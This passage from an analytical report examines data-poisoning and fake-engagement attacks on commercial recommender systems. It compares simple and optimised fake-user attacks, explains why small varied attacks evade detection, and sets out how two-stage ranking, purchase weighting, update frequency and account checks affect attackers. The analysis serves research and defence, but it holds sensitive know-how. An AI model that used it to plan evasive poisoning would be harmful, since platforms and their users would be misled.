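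After buying an account, the attacker still has to make it click on the right fillers and keep the platform from removing it. Accounts that sellers use for many customers are also poorly suited to a poisoning attack. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts in their sample also promoted cryptocurrency scams, commercial products and political pages. A collaborative filtering system would treat that activity as fillers, but nobody chose it to match the audience for the next customer's post.

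Many buyers of fake engagement may not care about the recommender. The standard package in the experiment contained likes, comments, views and followers, all of which other users can usually see. Thousands of likes make a post look popular even if the recommender ignores them, whereas computed fillers don't affect how popular it looks. After its 2019 experiment, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of bought engagement served commercial purposes. That estimate is consistent with buyers wanting their products to look popular, but it doesn't show whether they also hoped to influence the recommender.

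This explanation doesn't fit the fake clicks on Taobao, since shoppers don't normally see who has clicked on what. Those fraudsters wanted to change recommendations and, as far as anyone can tell, still used a simple rule.

Optimised attacks could also go unnoticed. A platform's logs contain clicks but not the reasons for them, so a fraudster who chose popular products with a surrogate model could leave much the same record as one who used a best-seller list. Searches for dense groups of accounts are also more likely to find large, repetitive attacks than a few varied accounts. *Meet Trick With Trick* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes highly concealed or small-scale poisoning as very difficult to characterise.

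The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that optimised fraud doesn't happen. Cheap fake accounts are the explanation with the most direct support, because researchers have measured their prices. This explanation may not hold on every platform, since an account on VKontakte costs about 90 times as much as one on Instagram, and attackers there save more by using fewer accounts. If platforms make fake accounts more expensive, they may also make optimisation more attractive.

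### How deployed systems differ from test models

In most laboratory tests, researchers train one model on a fixed set of ratings or clicks, add fake users and retrain it. A deployed system usually has more parts, and its data change constantly.

Large services often use a fast method to find candidates and a slower one to rank them. This should hinder an attacker, because the target has to get through both stages. The YouTube system that Yang and colleagues describe took candidates from the lists of videos the person had watched, then ranked them. Their targets still reached some of the personal lists, so two stages were not enough to stop the attack. But both stages relied heavily on joint visits. If the second stage used different evidence, such as how long people watch, false joint visits might get the target considered but not recommended. None of the live tests examined such a system.

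A recommender that uses content features, meaning information about the items themselves, is harder to fool into recommending an item to the wrong audience. On Yelp, a restaurant could appear only on the lists of others in the same city, so the researchers had fewer possible anchors. But sellers usually write their own titles and descriptions, so they can manipulate the content too, as in the laboratory tests on recommenders that read text.

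**Live platforms can give some actions more weight than others.** In laboratory data, every click often counts equally. eBay seemed to give more weight to visits by registered users, and Amazon replaced its view-based lists with purchase-based ones once a product sold well. Yang and colleagues did not attack the purchase-based lists because buying the products would have cost too much. That cost is one of the clearest obstacles in the evidence from live platforms, and it affects both simple and optimised attacks.

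Frequent updates help the attacker at first, because false data take effect sooner and he can see the result. On the sites that Yang and colleagues attacked, lists typically changed 24 to 48 hours after the false visits. Updates can also work against him if the platform deletes the false data before the next update, or if new visits by genuine users outweigh the false ones. Yang and colleagues recorded results only while their attack was running, so it is unclear how long the effect would have lasted.

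Account checks hinder attackers, but they have to work quickly. In the 2025 experiment, most fake engagement arrived within three days, and half the accounts were still there after five weeks. If a recommender updates every day or two, many of these accounts would have time to influence it. An account with a long list of computed fillers might need more time to prepare, giving the platform more chances to find it, but it might also look more like a real person's. The experiment tested only the sellers' ordinary accounts, so it can't show which effect is larger.

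Most laboratory tests end when the target enters users' recommendation lists. On a live site, the recommender also learns from whether genuine users then click on the target or ignore it. Suppose a co-visitation recommender starts showing a video next to a popular one. If viewers of the popular video click on it, they add genuine joint visits, and the attacker no longer has to supply false ones. If they ignore it, a system that records what people skip can move it down again. These reactions would help an attacker promoting something people like, but one promoting a poor product might lose the gains. None of the live studies measured this effect.

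These differences make it hard to predict how large the advantage of optimised fake users would be on a real platform. Some differences, such as the weight given to purchases, would weaken every attack. Others could change which attack does better, because they affect how many accounts survive and which clicks count. A platform could measure the advantage with an experiment like the one on Taobao, in which two groups of hired attackers control the same number of accounts, but one group follows a simple rule and the other uses computed clicks.
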